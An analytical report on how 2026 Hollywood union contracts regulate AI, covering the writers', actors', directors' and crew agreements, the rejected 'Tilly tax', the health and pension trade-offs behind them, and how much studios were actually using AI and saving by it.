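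The Animation Guild, a local union within IATSE, has its own contract for artists and other animation workers. That contract also dates from 2024 and expires on the same day. Its AI terms mainly provide for notice and consultation. They leave the final decision to the studio and set no minimum number of artists. This is a serious gap because image-generating models can do part of the guild members' daily work. Voice actors on the same series have firmer protection under SAG-AFTRA's animation contract, which forbids copying their voices without consent.

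For the 2027 talks, Hannan recommends that IATSE seek minimum staffing rules like those the writers won in 2023, and make using AI as expensive as not using it. With staffing rules, the union would at least not have to prove displacement, since it would only have to count the crew. The rules would be harder to write for crews than for writers' rooms, though, because a war film and a two-person drama need very different numbers of people.

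### Visual-effects workers

AI tools change what appears on screen most directly in visual effects, the craft with the least union protection. Studios send most of the work to outside effects companies, many of them overseas. Most artists at the American companies have no union contract, and IATSE's agreements with the studios do not cover them. The main exceptions in Hollywood are teams that studios employ directly, such as the effects workers at Marvel and Walt Disney Pictures, who voted to join IATSE in 2023.

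An effects company without a union contract can replace part of its staff with AI without notifying or consulting a union. If the company alters an actor's performance, the studio that hired it must still follow the actor's consent rules and consult the director about the shot. Neither rule protects the jobs of effects artists, such as those who paint out wires.

This also limits how much of the spread of AI can be attributed to contracts. If studios adopted AI fastest in visual effects, that could be because union rules slowed adoption elsewhere, but it could equally be for the simpler reason that effects artists already work on computers and can easily add a new tool.

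### Where the limits fall

*AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), from the employment lawyers at Jackson Lewis, describes the 2026 agreements with writers, actors and directors as focused on how companies govern their use of AI. The limits are strictest where AI would copy a particular person. Few apply when a studio works with its own material before it hires anyone, or when it sends work to a company without a union contract. "None" in the table means no union AI clause described so far restricts the task, though copyright law and a studio's own policies may.

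| Production task | Type of limit | What the studio must do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize scripts or generate premises in-house | None | Nothing |
| Give a writer an AI draft to rewrite | Payment, with disclosure | Pay at least the minimum for a first writer and say that AI produced the draft |
| Have a writer write with AI | Consent | Accept a refusal |
| License scripts to an outside developer of a public AI system | Notice only | Notify the WGA and, on request, discuss the deal |
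| Train a private model on the studio's own library | None | Nothing specific, though unions may ask about it at regular meetings |
| Generate concept art before hiring a director | None, unless union artists do the work | Nothing |
| Use AI to schedule a shoot | No limit on the tool | Keep the duties with a person under the DGA contract |
| Generate scenery or an effects shot | Consultation | Consult the director, who also directs the generated footage |
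| Use an actor's digital replica for new scenes | Consent and usually payment | Describe the use, obtain consent and pay for the days replaced |
| Cast a synthetic in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Show significant additional value and risk arbitration |
| Dub an actor's voice with AI | Consent, for shoots starting in July 2027 or later | Ask the actor; earlier productions need not |
| Replace artists at a non-union effects company | None | Nothing |

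## Why the unions settled for these terms in 2026

Each of the three unions that bargained in 2026 wanted a payment tied to AI and failed to get it. The writers wanted money when studios license scripts for training, the actors wanted a fee for every synthetic performer, and the directors wanted a share of revenue from public AI models. None went on strike over it. They instead accepted notice, consultation and arbitration. Their contracts also put large sums into their health and pension plans and run a year longer than usual.

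### Three deals in four months

The actors bargained first, from February 9 to March 15, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). They then paused so that the AMPTP could bargain with the writers, whose contract expired on May 1. The writers reached a tentative deal after only three weeks. In 2017, they and the AMPTP had bargained until less than an hour before the strike deadline, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. The actors resumed talks on April 27, three days after the writers ratified their deal, and had their own deal by May 2. The directors opened talks on May 11 and settled on June 9, according to ABC News' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026).

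| | Writers | Actors | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI payment they wanted | For licensing scripts to train AI | For each synthetic | A share of revenue from public AI models |
| Main new AI terms | Notice and discussion of licenses | The "significant additional value" test, with arbitration | Direction of AI footage; notice of licenses |
| Main benefit gain | $280 million in new company money for health | A pension merger and an extra 1% contribution | Health contributions up from 11.25% to 14% of pay |
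| Vote ended | April 24 | June 4 | June 25 |

The order in which the unions settled probably shaped the terms. The writers were the first to accept a four-year contract and a notice-and-discussion clause on training licenses, and the actors and directors then accepted much the same. Once the writers had settled for notice without guaranteed payment, the AMPTP had good reason not to offer the other unions more.

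The writers entered negotiations asking to be paid for the use of their work in AI. In The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*, John August, a co-chair of their negotiating committee, compared AI licensing to reruns. He argued that writers get a share when employers earn money from something derived from their work, and that this should cover both the training and what the model later produces. People close to the AMPTP told TheWrap that this demand would meet significant pushback. The writers won only the right to discuss payment. They can raise August's claim again in 2030, but nobody will be paid before then unless a company agrees to it.

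### The "Tilly tax"

Under the actors' proposal, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood, a production that used a synthetic performer would pay a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union actor for the role. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) reported on the idea in late March, during the pause in the actors' talks. Crabtree-Ireland had just told a labor conference in Washington that economic incentives must "drive work for humans".

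The guest role from the earlier example costs $13,000 with a human and $3,000 with a synthetic. With the fee added, the synthetic costs $16,000. For any role, the synthetic would cost more than the actor by exactly the price of making it. A producer might still save on travel or shooting days, but not on the performer's pay, and the union would not have to win an arbitration first.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The companies had similarly told the writers in 2023 that it was too early to deal with AI and that they preferred to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). A price set before anyone knows what synthetics are good for could easily be wrong, but a fee on something studios never do would cost them nothing. Their refusal makes more sense if they wanted to keep the option of using synthetics,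 or feared that other unions would demand a similar fee.

The arbitration process that replaced the fee could cost a producer more in a single case, because damages can exceed the actor's pay. It also lets the union object to a synthetic performer outright, whereas a fee would have allowed as many as a producer would pay for. But damages are less certain than a fee, because the union must learn of the synthetic, bring a case and win. In The News International's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland conceded that the terms do not prohibit synthetics but called them "a very strong disincentive".

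A version of the fee already exists in advertising, under SAG-AFTRA's three-year commercials contract, which took effect in April 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). If a commercial has at least one human actor on camera under the contract and also uses a synthetic performer, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees into the union's benefit funds. A session fee is the basic payment for working on a commercial. The producer also owes any applicable minimum fees for running the commercial. An actor's digital replica also costs at least 1.5 session fees, so a producer saves little by inventing a performer instead of copying one.

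The contract also forbids using a synthetic performer mainly to save money on human performers. A producer that breaks this rule owes the benefit plans everything a human would have earned.

If a commercial has no human actor on camera, however, the contract sets no price, and the producer only has to bargain in good faith over the amount. The rule is therefore weakest for the commercials that could replace the most people, and the union overstated its gains when it told members it had "removed economic advantages" for synthetics. Commercial actors are much better off than film actors on AI training, because producers need the union's consent to train generative AI on commercial actors' work.

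In 2025, advertisers accepted a fee similar to the one the studios refused a year later. That makes it hard to argue that such a fee is unworkable, although a formula for a 30-second commercial would have to change for a television series.

### Health plans and pensions

The writers' health plan was in serious financial trouble. Its in-network costs had grown 13% a year since 2019, while the industry shrank and fewer writers had work that brought in contributions. A writer could qualify for coverage by earning about $47,000 a year but, according to the WGA, had to earn nearly $190,000 to bring in enough contributions to cover the average cost of care.

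The new contract should bring the plan at least $321 million more over four years. The companies are adding $280 million, and the other $41 million is redirected from the writers' parental leave fund. On AI, the writers gave up a new demand but kept every protection from 2023. RedShark News therefore overstated the trade when it concluded that the writers had apparently given up AI enforcement for this money.

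There is better evidence that the writers traded a longer contract for health funding. TheWrap reported that the AMPTP was expected to ask for a longer contract in return for much higher health contributions. The deal provides $280 million over four years, or $70 million a year, compared with a projected $66 million over three years, or $22 million a year, from the 2017 deal. From 2027, writers will also pay premiums for their own coverage, which used to be free, and the most they can owe for in-network care in a year rises from $1,000 to $2,500.

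The actors' main gain was a long-delayed single pension plan. The Screen Actors Guild and AFTRA merged in 2012 but kept separate retirement plans, and some members could not qualify for benefits because their contributions were split between the two, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The studios agreed to a merged plan, due by January 2028, and an extra 1% in contributions. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* lists annual raises of only 3%, compared with 7% in the first year of the contract that ended the strike.

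The directors' health plan was on course to run out of reserves in 2030, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. The employers raised their contributions, and in exchange the guild agreed to recommend individual premiums and a higher earnings threshold for coverage. The guild also got a promise that senior studio leaders would lobby for a federal tax incentive for film production when they considered it strategically advantageous. When Christopher Nolan listed the guild's three priorities for DGA, he put the health plan first, jobs second and AI third.

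A strike over AI was especially unattractive because employers fund these plans with a percentage of what members earn, so contributions stop when members stop working. A union that went on strike for an AI payment in 2026 would have drained the health plan it was trying to rescue. The payment also might have been worth very little at first, since studios had not yet earned much from licensing or used synthetics at all.

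### What a four-year contract does to leverage

Hollywood unions have bargained every three years since the 1940s, which let them renegotiate as television reruns, home video and streaming changed the business. In 2026 the AMPTP's top priority was a longer stretch of "labor peace", according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. It pushed the writers to accept a five-year contract before settling for four years, Screen Daily reported. In *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, told its members that it had agreed to the extra year only once the employers made it worthwhile.

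The four-year term was a concession because the unions cannot strike over AI until the contracts expire. Tilly Norwood debuted in 2025, and the actors were already bargaining over synthetic performers in February 2026. If something equally unexpected appears in early 2027, the actors will have to wait about three years before they can threaten a strike over it. Some members argued that four years was a mistake for this reason.

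The freeze also binds the studios. If synthetics become cheap and convincing in 2028, a producer will still have to show "significant additional value", and the AMPTP cannot negotiate to remove that test until 2030. The four-year delay protects actors where the contract requires their consent, but it protects studios where the contract leaves them free to act, as when a studio trains a private model on its own library.

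Crabtree-Ireland defended the four-year term in an interview quoted in Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026). He said the longer term had required the right elements, including AI provisions strong enough to protect members for four years, gains in residuals, and the pension merger. He also said it did not set a pattern for later contracts, although by October the union had given its animation contracts four-year terms too.

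The unions kept one source of leverage, the threat of striking at the same time, as the writers and actors did in 2023. The writers' contract ends on May 1, 2030, and the actors' and directors' contracts end on June 30. The first chances to win new AI terms come sooner, when the crew contract expires in July 2027 and the commercials contract in March 2028.

### What the votes show

The actors approved their contract with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 17.6% of eligible members therefore voted yes.

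| Share of all eligible members | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 29.9% | 17.6% |
| Voted no | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Did not vote | 61.9% | 80.8% |

Support fell by about two-fifths, but opposition fell by four-fifths. In 2023, prominent members such as Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine gave AI as a reason to vote no (Fortune, 2023). If anger over AI had still been widespread in 2026, members had an obvious chance to show it in the ballot on the first contract to set a test for synthetics, but very few voted no.

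Low turnout does not show that the 80.8% of members who did not vote were content. Some may have thought the result was certain, and others may have been resigned to the terms or no longer working in film and television. Members also could not vote on AI separately, so someone who liked the pension merger but disliked the rule on synthetics had one vote for both. Some of the opposition was to the merger. Peter Antico, a former candidate for union office, campaigned against it, and a handful of national board members objected to it when the board approved the deal with 89% in favor.

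The writers' turnout also fell, from about 9,000 votes in 2023 to 4,738 in 2026, out of more than 11,000 members, according to Screen Daily. The 2023 vote followed a long strike, which would raise interest in any contract. The directors had a record 41% turnout in 2023 without striking, but the DGA gave no comparable figure in 2026.

### Weakness, choice or a good bargain

One explanation is that the unions were too weak to get more. Before the writers' talks began, the Los Angeles Times reporter Cerys Davies wrote that few observers expected another showdown while so many members were struggling to find work. Michele Mulroney, president of the WGA's western branch, replied that members had shown many times that they would fight. But the threat of a strike was less frightening than in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026)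 described the actors' talks as "drama-free", with a walkout never seeming likely.

The companies seem to have paid so much partly because they remembered the 2023 strikes, which had cost the studios billions of dollars. Union weakness alone doesn't explain the terms, since employers facing a union that cannot strike don't need to pay for an extra year of labor peace or triple the annual rate of new health money. Crabtree-Ireland credited the strikes with a "reset" in relations. One person with knowledge of the writers' talks gave some credit to Greg Hessinger, the AMPTP's new chief negotiator, who had once run the Screen Actors Guild. Both sources had an interest in praising the deals, but the speed of the talks is consistent with their accounts.

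Union leaders also say they chose to govern AI by contract. Crabtree-Ireland told the Washington conference that collective bargaining had been the fastest and most effective way to regulate the technology. The actors had never bargained for a ban. This explains why the unions sought conditions on AI, but not why they got weaker conditions than they wanted, since the "Tilly tax" and payment for training were also ways to govern it.

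The unions seem to have had some leverage and used most of it to win benefits. They got money for health and pensions, which members needed at once, and the studios got time. On AI, the unions mostly won rules that cost the studios little in 2026, and they failed wherever they asked for a guaranteed payment. The critics inside SAG-AFTRA who wanted tighter limits may still prove right, because the rules have not yet been tested while synthetic performers remain hypothetical. But those critics would have had to persuade members to risk their income and health coverage over a technology that studios were barely using to replace actors on screen.

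### The musicians who stopped recording

American musicians once won a payment that resembles the "Tilly tax". In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, told its members to stop making records, because radio stations and jukeboxes were playing them in place of live bands. Decca settled after about a year, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. The companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts. Congress outlawed such union-run funds in 1947, and after the union's second recording ban, in 1948, the industry set up a replacement under an independent trustee.

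The musicians had advantages that the actors lacked. Record companies could not make new band records without them, so the ban cut off the supply of the product that was taking their work. An actors' strike would hurt the studios by stopping ordinary production, but synthetics need no actor on set, so a strike would not stop anyone from generating them and might make them more tempting. The musicians could also keep playing live while they refused to record, which helped them hold out for more than two years. Records were already a large business in 1942, so there was revenue to share, whereas the studios could say in 2026 that synthetics had earned them nothing.

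The musicians' royalty was a few cents a record at most, which gave companies almost no reason to record less, and recorded music went on replacing live bands. The actors, by contrast, were asking for a fee equal to the pay of the person replaced. That would have removed the main financial reason to use a synthetic, so the studios had much more to lose by agreeing to it.

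## How widely studios were using AI by 2026

News reports in 2026 relied on Netflix's 300 titles and the Los Angeles Times' count of AI-related job advertisements to show that Hollywood had adopted AI. Both numbers are informative, but neither measures how many Hollywood films use AI or how much of the work it does.

### Netflix's 300 titles

In its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter*, dated July 16, 2026, Netflix wrote that its creative partners had used "GenAI workflows" in roughly 300 titles in 2026, at every stage from concept to delivery. Netflix did not define a workflow, so a series with one generated establishing shot would presumably count the same as *The American Experiment*, a documentary series with 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage.

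Netflix also gave no total to compare with the 300, so it's unclear what share of its titles involved AI. It isn't obvious which total to use, since Netflix wrote that its partners used AI in 2026 but didn't say the titles came out that year. Some may still have been in production.

Netflix said post-production had "the largest concentration of work" using AI, but gave no percentage. That phrase would be accurate even if 40% of the work were in post-production and the rest were spread over three other stages. Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) went further and put "the bulk of it" in post-production, and Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, also wrote that most of the work was done at that stage.

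The bigger problem with using Netflix's figure to judge the American unions is that many of the 300 titles were probably made outside the contracts those unions negotiated. Netflix makes films and series in more than 50 countries and did not break the number down by country. It named three of the titles: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil, and *The American Experiment*. Its best-known earlier example, *The Eternaut*, was Argentine.

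Netflix also did not explain how it counted. It may have counted reports made under the guidelines it published after its first on-screen use of generative AI in 2025. According to Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings*, these guidelines ask creators to flag early any generated elements that would appear in the finished work. Such a count would miss anything creators failed to flag, and might miss storyboards and other material that audiences never see.

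Lang calls the new figure of 300 a significant jump from the handful of examples Netflix had discussed before. Those included *The Eternaut* and the de-aging of characters in flashbacks, which Neowin's *Netflix says its doubling down on AI in its media and ads* reported from another letter to shareholders. But Netflix chose those examples for publicity and never presented them as a full list. With the new figure, Netflix disclosed more AI use, and it probably used AI more too, but nobody can calculate a growth rate by comparing 300 with a few selected examples.

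Netflix had a reason to count generously, because investors worried about growth like to hear about cheaper production. Its revenue growth had slowed from 16% in the first quarter to 13% in the second, and Fortune reported that its shares fell by as much as 9% after the results. But a listed company takes a legal risk if it gives shareholders a false number, so the figure of 300 productions is probably right under some definition. At the least, AI was common enough at Netflix by mid-2026 that hundreds of productions used it for something.

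Netflix wrote that in "some cases" productions would have had to leave out key shots without AI. On the earnings call the same day, its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said it was "many of the cases", according to Lang. A battle scene that nobody could have afforded to film without AI takes no work from anyone, but it adds as much to the count of productions using AI as a scene in which AI replaces 200 extras.

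### One job advertisement in ten

The Los Angeles Times published its survey of studio job postings on July 26. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the newspaper used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to build a program that collected postings from Disney, Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros., Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM. Almost 30 of the roughly 250 jobs open in late June, or about 12%, were related to AI. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026) also gives the figure of almost 30.

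The newspaper described these postings as "likely" connected to AI, so sorting them took some judgment, and the category was broad. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*, three Disney jobs were in "content security", which includes assessing AI tools but also watermarking and preventing piracy. Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony wanted people to apply AI to marketing, distribution and audience analysis. Jobs like predicting who will buy tickets are little evidence of how studios make films.

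Only Disney, Netflix and Amazon advertised AI jobs on the creative side. Their postings suggested that they were building repeatable methods for visual effects, animation, sound and dubbing. They also appeared to be developing their own generative models as well as using other companies' software. Industrial Light & Magic, Disney's effects company, wanted supervisors to develop new ways of working with AI. Skywalker Sound, Disney's audio company, seemed to be recruiting people to build models for soundtracks and for "voice transfer", which applies one speaker's tone and pitch to new material. Amazon was looking for an executive to spread AI tools across production.

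None of the postings were for making AI actors or AI that writes scripts. This is only weak evidence that the contracts discourage both, because a studio could get a machine-written outline from an ordinary chatbot without hiring anybody, and could buy a synthetic performer from an outside company.

A vacancy shows what a studio intends to do. The studio may never fill the job, or the person it hires may spend a year on a tool that no production adopts. Vacancies can also understate AI use, since existing staff and outside effects companies can use AI without a new posting. Film crews are mostly freelancers whom productions hire one project at a time, often by word of mouth, so corporate job pages leave out most of the people who make films. Semafor described the result as a share of "Hollywood job adverts", which is too broad a term for openings at seven companies.

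The survey also had no count from an earlier year to compare with. The closest evidence of a trend is a single job at Netflix, "Manager, Generative Workflows", which TechFeed reports did not exist a year before. The manager would bring AI into Netflix's planned films for the United States and Canada. Netflix wrote in the advertisement that the industry had many plans for generative AI but that few had been tested in real production. Within weeks of the advertisement, Netflix was telling investors about 300 titles that used AI. Both statements can be true if most of those titles used AI for only a few shots, or if Netflix's American films lagged behind its productions elsewhere in using AI.

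### Testimony that studios hide their use

Many studios hiring for AI "never talk about it in public", Yoland Yan told the Los Angeles Times. Yan co-founded ComfyUI, which helps studios combine different AI tools. Others in the industry compared AI to cosmetic surgery, which everyone knows about and few admit to. Peter Woodbridge, who has written a book on AI and entertainment, told The Economist that the attitude of many studios was "don't ask, don't tell".

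Slashdot's *Hollywood Already Uses Generative AI (And Is Hiding It)* summarizes an earlier New York Magazine report that gave a similar account, based on industry sources. According to the report, every major studio was experimenting with generative AI, and nearly 100 AI studios were operating in Hollywood. Lionsgate had gone further than most in public, partnering with the AI company Runway to build a model trained on its film archive. Its executives planned to generate trailers from scripts before shooting began, presumably to help sell the films.

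Yan's testimony deserves some discount because his company does business with the studios he was describing, and people who sell a tool gain if customers believe that everyone else already uses it. His remark was also about hiring, not about what ends up on screen. But the claim of concealment doesn't depend on him alone, and there is a clear motive for it. People were furious when the editor of *The Brutalist* admitted using AI to improve the lead actors' Hungarian accents, according to The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies*, and that reaction gave other editors a reason to hide any use of their own.

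Concealment does more than make the counts too low. Any count based on disclosure can be written as

recorded use = actual use × share of users who disclose it.

Some of the apparent surge in AI use in 2026 may have come from people becoming more open about it, if protest had previously kept them quiet. Suppose, for example, that half of all productions use AI and a fifth of those admit it, so the recorded rate is 10%. If half still use it a year later but two-fifths of those admit it, the recorded rate doubles to 20%. A July report from the news agency AFP, published as eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), described the industry as weaving AI into productions "more and more openly". The Russian film site Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, which summarized a Variety feature, also noted that producers now talked publicly about what AI saved them.

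People are also more willing to disclose uses of AI that helped a production than uses that replaced workers. A director may happily describe generating a flood to spare the cast a dangerous stunt, but is unlikely to mention the extras or assistant editor who weren't hired because of AI. Public examples may therefore understate how often AI replaces people rather than helping them.

The unions also hear about AI use in their regular confidential meetings with the studios. According to TechFeed, the studios say they have not yet used AI to replace a human completely, and the unions have no evidence that productions are using generative AI to create performances. The studios have an interest in saying so, but SAG-AFTRA would have good reason to publicize any violation it found. This is better evidence than the absence of job postings, though it covers only the most extreme use.

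### Asking the people who do the work

A survey of crews could get around some of these problems, because effects artists and assistant editors know what software they used. No survey seems to have asked a representative sample of Hollywood film workers. A well-known survey from late 2023, which CVL Economics conducted for groups including the Animation Guild, covered 300 executives and managers in entertainment. Managers know what their companies buy and plan, but not necessarily what software freelancers use at home. The survey also predates the video models that studios were using in 2026.

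A useful survey would ask about specific tasks on the respondent's last production, since "Do you use AI?" means different things to a sound editor and a storyboard artist. People who fear for their next job may not answer honestly, a problem social scientists often handle with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked on a weekend", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I used generative AI without telling the production". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of respondents have used it secretly, and nobody has had to admit it directly. The method needs a large sample, which the unions could draw from their membership lists.

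### Common uses and rare ones

The sources agree more on what studios use AI for than on how often they use it, and all of them mention effects work. At a film festival run by Runway, Netflix senior director Girish Balakrishnan said Netflix had used AI to generate crowds of football fans in *Brasil 70* and establishing shots for fight scenes in *Glory*, according to TechFeed. On a SAG-AFTRA production, the rule on synthetics might cover the generated fans but not the establishing shots.

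This kind of use is also older than the strikes, so today's count of AI projects did not start from zero when the writers walked out. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy notes that the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, released in 2022, acknowledged the benefits of AI tools.

Previsualization is probably just as common but is harder to detect in the finished film. Duke reports that Martin Scorsese backed an AI image company and used its tool to storyboard a new film. The best-known example in editing and sound is the use of AI on the accents in *The Brutalist*. Most of the evidence on AI dubbing comes from studios' recruitment, so dubbing may have been less established than effects work, or just less visible.

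The use of AI to reformat video for phones is easier to confirm because companies openly sell the service. Social Department, a Los Angeles startup, cuts old series into scenes for social media, and its founder told The Economist that AI is especially useful for turning horizontal video into vertical. Amazon's cloud business does similar work for Fox's sports broadcasts. These uses spread AI through the industry without changing how anyone writes, acts or shoots.

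Fully AI-generated productions are much rarer, and few have come from the major studios. The A.V. Club mentions a Revolutionary War miniseries that the director Darren Aronofsky made with AI, and a film starring a digital replica of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. No major studio is known to have released a film with a synthetic performer in the lead.

This could change first in animation. Amazon ordered three AI animated series in May 2026 through a fund for creators who work with AI, according to TechFeed. Netflix was recruiting for INKubator, which it described in job listings as a "GenAI-native animation studio" for shorts and specials. After Cartoon Brew reported on the listings, Netflix called INKubator an "artist-led" incubator and said that its main animation studio would keep its traditional techniques. Lang suspects that the 300-title figure will make some readers doubt that assurance,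 although Netflix named no animated productions among the 300.

Generated scripts are the hardest use of AI to measure. No studio has acknowledged filming one, but a script carries no visible sign of how it was written. The disclosure rule in the writers' contract does not cover the public, and a writer who uses a chatbot may tell nobody. Synthetic lead actors are rare because anyone could see them, but generated scripts may only seem rare because nobody admits to them.

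### India and China

Producers in India and China have released AI-generated series, which Hollywood's major studios have not done. In October 2025 the Indian streaming service JioHotstar began showing *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, a series based on the ancient epic and made with AI-generated images. Disney, which bargains with SAG-AFTRA, had a financial interest in the series because it owned a minority stake in the service's parent company. China's state broadcaster showed a series of AI-generated animations based on classical poems in early 2024. The makers of Chinese micro-dramas increasingly use AI in place of actors.

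These releases show that the software could make a series good enough to show to at least some audiences, so Hollywood's restraint can't be explained by an inability to do so. Producers in neither country work under an industry-wide contract like SAG-AFTRA's, so the contrast with Hollywood is what one would expect if the American rules were holding studios back.

An Indian re-release illustrates what such a rule might do. In August 2025, Eros re-released the 2013 film *Raanjhanaa* in Tamil with a new, AI-altered ending in which the hero survives. The director, Aanand L. Rai, and the star, Dhanush, publicly objected, but Eros released it anyway. On a film made under SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, a producer would probably need the actor's consent to change a character's fate like this. The case shows that one owner was willing to make such a change, but it is little evidence of how often American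 studios would do so if they could.

The trouble with the wider comparison is that the countries differ in much more than their unions:

- **Budgets.** The producer of a low-cost micro-drama risks little if the result looks cheap.
- **Audiences.** People watch micro-dramas on phones, a minute or two at a time, where flaws in a face are harder to see. Gods and mythical battles also suit artificial-looking images better than a kitchen argument does.
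- **Law.** The US Copyright Office will not register material that a machine generated without human authorship, which gives a studio a strong reason of its own to avoid a fully generated film. In 2023 a Beijing court recognized copyright in an AI-generated picture because of the choices its user had made.
- **Technology policy.** China's government promotes AI across the economy, and its state broadcaster made one of the first AI series itself. The same government has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so its producers are not free of rules either.

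Any of these could explain the contrast without the unions. Copyright seems the strongest explanation of them because, like the actors' contract, it discourages productions with few humans in them.

A fairer test would stay inside one company and compare tasks as well as countries. Netflix makes series in both India and the United States, with access to the same tools and under the same guidelines. Suppose it published these figures, which are invented here:

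| Share of titles using AI for | United States | India | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery, which the actors' contract leaves free | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Crowds of synthetics, which it restricts | 20% | 45% | 25 points |

The 10-point gap in scenery would reflect budgets, tastes and everything else that makes Indian productions more likely to use AI. If those factors affected crowds equally, they would account for 10 points of the 25-point gap in crowds, and the other 15 would be a rough estimate of how much AI use the actors' rules prevent. This estimate could be wrong if, for instance, Indian films need more crowd scenes. Netflix must already have much of this information, since it counted the 300 titles, and a breakdown by country and task would be better evidence of the unions' effect than the total is.

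## What productions report saving with AI

The size of the savings from AI matters for judging the protests, because the more a studio saves, the more reason it has to put up with criticism. Producers report large savings on particular scenes, but savings on whole productions are much less certain, mostly because few producers publish their budgets.

The best-known figures come from executives and directors, several of whom own or sell the tools. Each figure depends on an estimate of what the scene would have cost without AI. None comes from a controlled comparison, in which two teams would make the same scene, one with AI and one without, and record their hours and spending.

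### Netflix's two examples

The creators of *The Eternaut* made its building-collapse sequence with Eyeline, a group inside Netflix's own effects company. According to Netflix's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Ted Sarandos told investors that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken with traditional effects tools. He gave no figure for money saved, but said a series on that budget could not have afforded the sequence otherwise.

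The series probably saved nothing on the collapse, because without AI the producers would have left it out or shown something simpler. It's also unclear whether Netflix meant that the sequence was ready in a tenth of the days or that artists spent a tenth of the hours on it. Only the second would cut the wage bill by 90%.

Netflix (2026) did claim a saving for *The American Experiment*. Sarandos told investors that the documentary's 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage took half the time and half the money of "previous options", but he didn't say which options he meant. Filming a battle with hundreds of costumed extras costs far more than panning across an old painting of it, so AI footage at half the price of the filmed battle could easily cost more than the shot of the painting. He also said that AI had expanded the series in ways that "wouldn't have been feasible before", which suggests that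 Netflix would not have paid for some of the footage at the old price.

He didn't mention the cost of the tools either. Netflix owns Eyeline, and in March 2026 it bought the AI company InterPositive, reportedly for up to $600 million. The cost per minute looks much lower if Netflix leaves out what it spent developing or buying its software.

Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, reported the claim alongside Netflix's content budget for the year, which could reach $20 billion. But a saving on 17 minutes of a five-episode series doesn't show how much AI could save across that budget. Netflix still expected its content expenses to grow by about 10% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% over the previous five years, and Sarandos said the company would probably put any savings into more content.

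### How Jon Erwin made *Moses*

The boldest claims of savings concern *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-episode Amazon series starring Ben Kingsley. Jon Erwin filmed it on a virtual stage, where actors perform in front of a large LED wall that displays the setting. Disney's *The Mandalorian* used such a wall in 2019, but its artists spent months building the digital backgrounds before the shoot.

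Generative AI shortens that step. Traditional software calculates how light and water would behave in a scene, which can take a long time. Semafor explains that a generative model has already done most of its computing during training, and it makes a scene look realistic by predicting its appearance based on patterns in real footage. A crew can therefore change the time of day or add a figure in the background while the actors are still on the stage.

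Erwin thought of the series over Christmas, wrote it in January and used AI to generate a four-minute trailer. Amazon approved the project the same month. Kingsley was free only briefly, and Erwin told a conference that he prepared the production in three weeks and shot it in one week, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*.

The crew built only part of what viewers see. Cardboard boxes stood in for the columns of Pharaoh's palace, and AI covered them with carvings. The set had room for 20 extras, so AI added hundreds more. For the parting of the Red Sea, the team wrote prompts for 18 versions, discarded the ones that failed, and projected a tidal wave on the wall for Kingsley to react to. Generating the water took less than an hour. Erwin said it would once have taken weeks.

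Editors and AI artists worked on the same floor. They received each scene within minutes of filming and showed the cast and director a nearly finished version. Much of the method's appeal is that the director can repeat a shot that doesn't work before the actors go home. On a conventional effects film, the director might discover the problem weeks later and have to pay for a reshoot. Erwin used AI to make Kingsley look younger, but not to replace his performance.

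### What *Moses* and *House of David* cost

Erwin told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that this way of working is three to five times faster and costs less than 30% as much, which means a saving of more than 70%. The interview also appeared in the Miami Herald as *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Erwin introduced the claim with "I think you can do those things", so he was giving his opinion of the method, not reporting the costs of *Moses*, whose budget he declined to disclose.

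In the same interview, when the reporter asked about the extras whom AI had displaced, Erwin replied that the question wasn't what *Moses* would have cost otherwise, because nobody would have made it. He may be right, since executives told him to come up with a smaller idea when he pitched his earlier series *House of David*. But if nobody would have made *Moses* conventionally, any percentage saving depends on a guess about what it would have cost.

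Erwin also has a commercial interest in the method. He is chief executive of Innovative Dreams, a production services company that will rent its virtual stages to other studios. According to Broadcast, he launched the company in April 2026 with Amazon's cloud business and Luma, an AI company. Amazon, which backs the company, also released the series.

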